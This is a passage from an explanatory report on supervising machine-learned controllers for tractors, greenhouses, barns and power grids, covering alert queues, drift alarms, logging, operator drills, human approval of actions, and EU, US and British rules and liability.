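But alerts arrive at random, so some have to wait. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random handling times, the average time from an alert to its resolution is

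1 / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of alerts per hour and μ is the number that one person could handle in an hour of continuous work. Here that is 1/(30 − 20) of an hour, or 6 minutes, of which 4 are waiting. On average, two of the ten tractors are standing idle.

| Tractors | Minutes busy per hour | Average time to clear an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 40 | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 48 | 10 minutes |
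| 14 | 56 | 30 minutes |
| 15 | 60 | The queue keeps growing |

Small changes in handling time have a large effect. If the supervisor must also make a half-minute call to someone beside the tractor before it restarts, the average for ten tractors rises from 6 to 15 minutes. Without the call, a second supervisor sharing the queue cuts the average from 6 minutes to 2.25.

The formula slightly overstates the wait because a stopped tractor raises no further alerts, but it understates the wait when alerts arrive together. For example, if a dust cloud stops all ten tractors at once, the last one restarts after about 20 minutes.

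When a tractor has stopped safely in a field, a delay loses only working time, but a poultry house with failed ventilation gets hotter while its alert is in the queue. If ten poultry houses produced the same workload as the ten tractors, about 8 per cent of alerts would take longer than 15 minutes to clear, by which time birds in a closed house could be dying. Moving urgent alerts to the front of the queue reduces their average clearing time to a little over 3 minutes, provided they are rare. But a regional power cut would make every house urgent at once, and the last of ten would again wait about 20 minutes.

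Equipment that cannot stop safely needs a fallback that starts without the supervisor's action, such as a backup generator or a thermostat that opens the heating valve. The supervisor has to confirm that the fallback has started and send someone if it has not. The number of sites per supervisor should depend on how many could fail together and how quickly somebody can reach them, not on the average number of alerts.

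### Monitoring that needs no constant attention

People cannot closely watch a controller for months while it is working properly. Marot and colleagues think that the control-room practice of supervising everything on dozens of screens has already reached its limit. Software can do the routine monitoring and alert a person when something changes.

The simplest check compares every input with its range in the training data. If the lowest outdoor temperature in that data was −12 °C, a reading of −14 °C should trigger the fallback or a call, depending on the operating envelope. The software can also check for unfamiliar pairs of inputs, such as bright sun with a low indoor temperature.

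A drift alarm looks for small errors that persist. One standard method, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

S_new = max(0, S + e − k)

Here e is the latest error and k is an allowance for normal variation. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. Suppose a model predicts how much heat a greenhouse needs each night, and its errors normally scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 4 per cent. The grower sets k to 2 and h to 16. If scale in the pipes raises the heat needed by 4 per cent, S grows by about 2 a night and the alarm sounds after roughly eight nights. An alarm based on single nights would need a threshold of 11 per cent to give equally few false alarms, about one in 11 months. It would take around 25 nights to detect the same fault. These figures assume that each night's error is independent of the last. Several unusually windy nights in a row could set off the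 alarm when nothing has drifted.

Operators can also monitor how many actions the safety filter blocks each day. If it normally blocks four, chance alone would produce a day with 11 or more about once a year, so such a day is worth investigating. Two days in a row without any blocked actions should also prompt a test, in case the filter has stopped working.

Operators can also run the fallback controller in the background and record what it would have done. Some differences are normal, since a learned controller that always matched the fallback would be pointless. A sudden increase is worth investigating. If both controllers read the same faulty sensor, their actions can match and still be wrong.

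All these checks produce false alarms, and the rarer real faults are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the body that enforces reliability standards in Texas, Dziho (2026) demonstrates a model that labels points on a small grid as normal or at risk of voltage problems. It labelled 84 per cent of the points correctly, missing 5 of the 21 at risk and raising false alarms on 2 of the 24 normal ones. Nearly half the points were at risk. If only one in 100 were, the same error rates would produce about 11 false alarms for every correct one.

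The number of false alarms also grows with the number of checks. A thousand checks that each give one false alarm a year will interrupt somebody nearly three times a day. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Each alarm should therefore have a named person to respond and a first action, and the operator should remove any alarm that has neither.

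### Logs that can explain an action

A complete log contains everything needed to repeat the controller's decision:

- the exact inputs the policy received, including missing and late readings;
- the version of the policy, the input scaling and the filter's limits;
- the action proposed, the filter's response and the command sent;
- what the equipment then did;
- any override, with the person's name and reason.

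CISA and its partners say the AI system should have its own identity in the logs, distinct from ordinary users and machines. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether a person or the AI system opened a valve.

All log entries need timestamps from the same clock. After the 2003 blackout, the lack of synchronised recorders made the sequence of events very difficult to reconstruct, according to NERC. If the heating log's clock runs two minutes behind the vent log's, heating that came on in response to the vents opening can appear to have started first.

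Limited storage is rarely a good reason to discard data. A policy that reads 500 numbers every five minutes, at eight bytes each, produces about 1.2 megabytes a day, or 420 megabytes a year. Camera images from a driverless tractor take up far more space, so its owner might keep only the minutes around each stop, override and close approach, plus a random sample of normal driving. Without the sample, the log would omit cases where the cameras missed a person who came to no harm.

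### Practising without the controller

Staff who rarely operate equipment by hand get slower and less accurate at it. When the controller hands over to them in the worst conditions, they have had less practice than before it was installed. Marot and colleagues argue that operators of automated systems need more skill than before, because the situations left to them are the hardest. They recommend regular training and manual problem-solving, and note that learning an unfamiliar part of the grid can take months.

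To stay in practice, a grower could run one compartment by hand for a day each month, including at least one day in hard frost. Over a year, this would lose about 3 per cent of the controller's savings, or roughly €100 if it saves €3,000. Grid control-room staff can practise on a simulator, where nobody loses power if they make a mistake.

Whoever runs a drill should record each person's time and result separately, since a team can pass every drill because one experienced member does all the work. Some drills should also remove the usual sources of information. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses. For example, a grower can tell that a valve has failed to open by feeling that the heating pipe is cold, without looking at the screen.

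### Does approving each action make it safe?

Many operators plan to keep a learned controller safe by having a person approve each action. CISA and its partners give good reasons for involving people. Operators have information that the software lacks, such as a maintenance crew's plans for the afternoon. They can correct errors, and making decisions keeps them in practice for emergencies. Viebahn and colleagues argue that GridOptions reduces over-reliance by showing the evidence for and against several plans, so the operator has to compare them instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer.

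The argument against requiring a supervisor to approve each proposal is that approval becomes a formality when the controller is nearly always right. Suppose the controller makes one proposal every five minutes and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A supervisor will see 96 proposals in an eight-hour shift and a dangerous one about every ten shifts. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and their approval record will look almost the same as a careful colleague's.

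Careful review also blocks some good actions. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and the supervisor catches 80 per cent of dangerous proposals but wrongly refuses 2 per cent of good ones. For every 1,000 proposals, the supervisor then prevents an average of 0.8 dangerous actions and makes about 20 needless refusals. The review is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does more than 25 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That may well be true of a switching error on a grid, but probably not of a slightly early change to a greenhouse lamp.

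Neither side has a good measurement from a grid control room or a farm. The GridOptions evaluation could have provided one, but it contained no bad advice. For now, the case for human approval is strongest for rare decisions that can wait, such as adopting a switching plan for the next day. For frequent decisions, automatic limits and alarms make better use of the supervisor's attention. People can still catch failures without approving each action, as the team did in the 2024 greenhouse trial when its algorithm stopped watering the tomatoes.

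Where supervisors still approve the controller's proposals, the screen can require more than a click. The supervisor might choose between two plans, or write down the temperature they expect in an hour before seeing the controller's prediction. Managers should also include wrong proposals in regular training, on a system that cannot send them to the equipment, and record how many each person catches. Until they have that figure, they should assume in their safety case that supervisors will catch none, and rely on the filter and the fallback.

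## What the law requires and who answers for a failure

Most of the law that binds an operator in December 2026 does not mention learned controllers. It requires a result, such as a reliable grid or a safe workplace, and the operator has to deliver it whether a person or a learned controller chose the action. Most rules written for AI take effect later.

| Place | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
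|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act: support staff in learning about the AI they use | Binding |
| EU | AI Act: duties for high-risk AI in energy supply | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| EU | Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027; an older directive applies until then |
| EU | AI requirements for machinery | Due by 2 August 2028 |
| EU | New product liability rules | Cover products first supplied after 9 December 2026 |
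| United States | NERC's reliability standards | Binding on companies in the bulk power system |
| New York | Utilities report their uses of AI | Binding |
| California | Operator at the controls of moving farm machines | Binding |
| Great Britain | Ofgem's guidance on AI | Guidance |
| United States | NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in control rooms | Guidance |
| Several countries | Joint guidance of December 2025 | Guidance |

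### High-risk energy uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under the critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A power company therefore has to work out whether its controller is a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that software used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

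No court has applied the new wording to a learned controller, so the classifications below are only a reading of the text.

| System | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that disconnects customers to prevent a grid collapse | High-risk | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Learned voltage controller in closed loop, sold to cut line losses | Probably high-risk | A failure could cause a blackout |
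| Demand forecast that planners check | Probably not high-risk | A bad forecast acts only through people |
| Heating policy in one greenhouse | Probably not high-risk | The grower does not supply energy to others |
| Thermostat with hand-written rules | Outside the Act | It is not an AI system |

The voltage controller is the hardest to classify. One of the Act's original recitals describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. A supplier could argue that a grid needs voltage control to function, so the controller falls outside the entry. A utility that relied on this argument would be taking a considerable risk, because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

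The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human decision. The supplier has to document why the system poses no significant risk and register it. A system that only gives advice is not exempt on that ground alone if the advice materially influences what the operator does.

### Duties on risk, logs and oversight

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A utility that trains a policy for its own control room is both provider and deployer.

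The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It must test the system before release against measures and probability thresholds it set beforehand. The training data must suit the place and setting where the system will be used, so a provider would have to justify using a policy trained on one region's grid in another region. The system must also record events automatically.

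To allow human oversight, the provider has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act mentions a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". For a controller that runs a barn's fans, stopping safely has to mean handing control to the fallback.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A utility may want to keep them longer, because it might not discover a winter fault until the following winter.

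These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, the main duty under the Act for most operators of learned controllers is to help staff learn about the AI they work with, though operators do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

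Controllers in service before the new date are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type, so a supplier that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling unchanged copies.

It is unclear whether retraining ends this exemption. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its original assessment. A controller that predates the duties may never have had such an assessment. Buyers should ask for the supplier's position in writing, especially if the supplier retrains the policy every few weeks.

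### Farm machines and the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. It covers both complete machines and software sold as a safety component, according to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*.

An independent body must assess a safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to such a system built into a machine. A network that detects people and keeps learning in the field clearly fits this description. It is less certain whether a frozen network does, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". Its maker could argue that its behaviour no longer evolves, while an inspector could reply that machine learning produced the behaviour. A buyer should ask whether an independent body assessed the detection system,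 and ask for the certificate.

Machines with self-evolving control systems must stay within their defined task and area of movement. They must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data are kept for a year.

The regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must work in an enclosed, protected area or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. A remote supervisor must be able to stop it and receive warnings of danger, and it must not run when the supervisory function is inactive. These rules do not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

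Tractors mostly fall under a different law, the EU's 2013 regulation on approving farm and forestry vehicles. It defines a tractor as a vehicle designed to reach at least 6 kilometres an hour whose main function is pulling. A slower vineyard robot or a self-propelled feed mixer would therefore normally come under the Machinery Regulation, as would machinery mounted on a tractor. Makers of driverless tractors should be able to say which law they applied to each part of the product.

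Tractors were already outside the AI Act's full high-risk duties, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same category. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, makers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticizes the change and attributes it to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in the meantime. The deadline is also the date on which the high-risk duties start for AI in other regulated products. The main uncertainty for buyers is what the Commission will write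 into the new requirements, which will determine the effect of the new arrangement.

### NERC's standards when software makes the decision

NERC's reliability standards are binding in the United States, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them. They apply to companies that own or run parts of the bulk power system but generally not to local distribution or farms.

A legal review on Mondaq (2026) raises the question of whether a company faces the same enforcement for a violation caused by AI as for one caused by a human decision. The standards place their duties on the company, so a company that hands a decision to software has no obvious defence. For example, standard TOP-001 gives a transmission operator a set time, never more than 30 minutes, to correct a breach of the limits that guard against cascading failures. If a learned controller let such a breach last 40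 minutes, the operator would have violated the standard.

Intent can still affect the penalty. According to Mondaq, companies can face penalties for unintentional violations, but NERC also considers whether the company had a compliance programme, reported the violation itself and cooperated with investigators. A utility that kept complete logs and acted on its alarms would be in a better position than one that could not explain what its controller did.

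NERC's cybersecurity standards may restrict learned controllers more in practice. CIP-010 requires companies to control and document changes to the systems it covers. A company that updated its control policy as often as the Jiangsu team did would have to authorise and record every new version. A policy frozen except for two planned updates a year is much easier to manage.

When control software also trades electricity, generators using similar AI models could face allegations of market manipulation even if they never meant to coordinate, according to Mondaq.

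### What state regulators have done

According to the same review, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations by August 2026, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York acted on 17 September, after the period the review covers.

New York's order also goes further than Arizona's inquiry. In a docket opened on 24 March, an Arizona commissioner "requests" information from utilities, and the commission promised a workshop before the end of the year, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026). New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, by 16 November. They must also disclose their policies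 and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Further reports will follow twice a year, and the commission will use them to decide what rules it needs, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

In the first stage, utilities describe their own systems, so the word "audit" overstates what happens. The order's definition of AI includes software that only makes predictions or recommendations, so the inventories will be much more useful if they state which systems can move equipment without a person's approval.

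In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state regulator for a similar review, including how much human oversight each system has, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). A petition creates no duty for utilities unless the regulator acts on it. None of these steps specifies what a learned controller may do.

### Ofgem's guidance in Great Britain

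Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance called *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025. It recommends good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills, with precautions matched to the risk. The guidance creates no new duties. Companies that use AI are still bound by licence conditions, workplace safety law and cybersecurity rules, so a network company could follow the guidance and still breach its licence.

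### California's operator rule

California regulates driverless farm machines under a workplace safety rule from 1977, before such machines existed. The rule requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Agri-Pulse reports that it was meant to prevent rollovers and stop people from jumping off moving machines. An operator may work from outside the normal driving position, but only within 10 feet of the controls and at no more than 2 miles an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice.

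California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected Monarch Tractor's petition in 2022. It had already denied an earlier petition, which it considered in May 2019. Cal/OSHA had found little research on the machines' safety.

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA issued a memo that allows driverless machines in empty fields. Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* reports that no people may be present, while Agri-Pulse reports that no workers may be in the "zone of danger". The difference matters for the vineyard robots near Hopland, because a person in the field controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner thinks the empty-field exception covers such night work, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed this.

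The board set up an advisory committee in November 2024, and staff then described four options:

- allow only light, slow machines of low power in fields with people;
- require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing;
- require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses;
- make no new rule and rely on case-by-case exemptions.

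Farm groups and equipment makers argue that the rule keeps people in danger. Tractor rollovers are the leading cause of fatal farm accidents, and a driverless sprayer keeps workers away from pesticides. These benefits protect the driver, but the dispute is mainly about other people in the field. The California Farm Bureau also points out that similar machines already work without a rider in the state's parks and along its roads.

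The makers also object to the delay. An investor on the committee said that young companies raise money for about 18 months at a time and could fail while waiting a year for a permit. Michael Miiller, of the state's winegrape growers' association, expected hundreds of applications to overwhelm Cal/OSHA.

Labour representatives want better evidence first. A member of the operating engineers' union asked for more information on accidents and near misses. Worker advocates worry about the safety of people near the machines and about job losses, which are outside Cal/OSHA's authority.

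Miiller calls the result an impasse, because unions want data from Californian workplaces and the rule prevents farms from collecting it. He overstates the problem, since Monarch collected some under an experimental exemption, though by late 2025 only Monarch had completed that process. Data from other places is little help, because accident reports rarely distinguish driverless machines from ordinary ones. Adding a box for driverless machines to the accident form would be an easy first step, whatever the board decides about the machines.

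The Mendocino Voice found that, as of 31 August 2026, the board had not begun to change the rule or put the subject on any agenda that year. A California farm therefore still needs an exemption to run a driverless tractor near workers.

### Technical standards

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. These are the main ones for the machines and safety functions discussed here:

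| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 18497 | Safety of highly automated farm machines |
| ISO 25119 | Safety-related control systems on tractors and farm machines |
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions in electronic and programmable systems generally |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Use of AI in safety functions |

The Farm Bureau wants California to accept machines that meet international standards, but staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board noted that the 2018 edition of ISO 18497 sets out principles without specific benchmarks. A four-part edition followed in 2024, with parts on obstacle protection, operating zones and verification. A buyer still needs the maker's own figures on how often the machine fails to detect people.

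ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), until the EU adopts specific standards, makers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and should also consider the latest science to limit their liability.

### Who pays when a machine hits someone

Suppose a fruit farm in the EU buys a new driverless sprayer in March 2027. In June the software supplier updates the network that detects obstacles, and the sprayer's maker installs the update without repeating its tests of whether the sprayer detects crouching people. The farmer sends a picker into the rows, although the manual forbids it. The sprayer hits the picker and then destroys young trees worth €25,000. The picker loses €60,000 in earnings and medical costs.

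| Party | The picker's injury | The farmer's trees |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Liable if the sprayer was defective, even without negligence | Liable only under the sales contract or national negligence law |
| Software supplier | Also liable if its network was defective | Liable only under a contract with the farmer or negligence law |
| Farmer | May be liable under national workplace law | Bears any loss that nobody else pays |

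The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law, treats software as a product. It covers injuries but excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a grower whose crop freezes because of a faulty controller cannot use it to recover the loss.

If the maker and the software supplier were both liable, the picker could claim the full €60,000 from either, and the two would divide the cost between them. The farmer's mistake would not reduce that claim, though the maker might seek a contribution from the farmer. The warning in the manual might not protect the maker, because courts consider foreseeable use, and it is foreseeable that people will walk into an orchard.

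The picker would still have to prove that the sprayer was defective. A court can order the companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect if they refuse. The logs could show that the new version missed a person the old one detected, or that the farmer had switched off a warning.

If the farmer had retrained the network without the maker's involvement, the maker could argue that the defect did not exist when it supplied the machine, and the farmer would have a much weaker claim for the trees.

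In the United States, liability for a failure depends on state law. For power plants, Mondaq lists product liability claims against AI vendors, negligence claims against the operator for poor testing or oversight, and possibly strict liability if AI controls safety-critical systems. On a farm, workers' compensation usually covers an injured employee and prevents a negligence claim against the employer, but the employee can often still sue the maker.

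Standard business insurance may exclude losses related to AI or cyber incidents, so the farmer should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers a wrong decision by the software when nobody has attacked it. The purchase contract should state who approves each update, who keeps the logs, and who pays for a lost crop. If the maker limits its liability to the price of a €295 control unit, the farmer bears almost all of a €100,000 crop loss.
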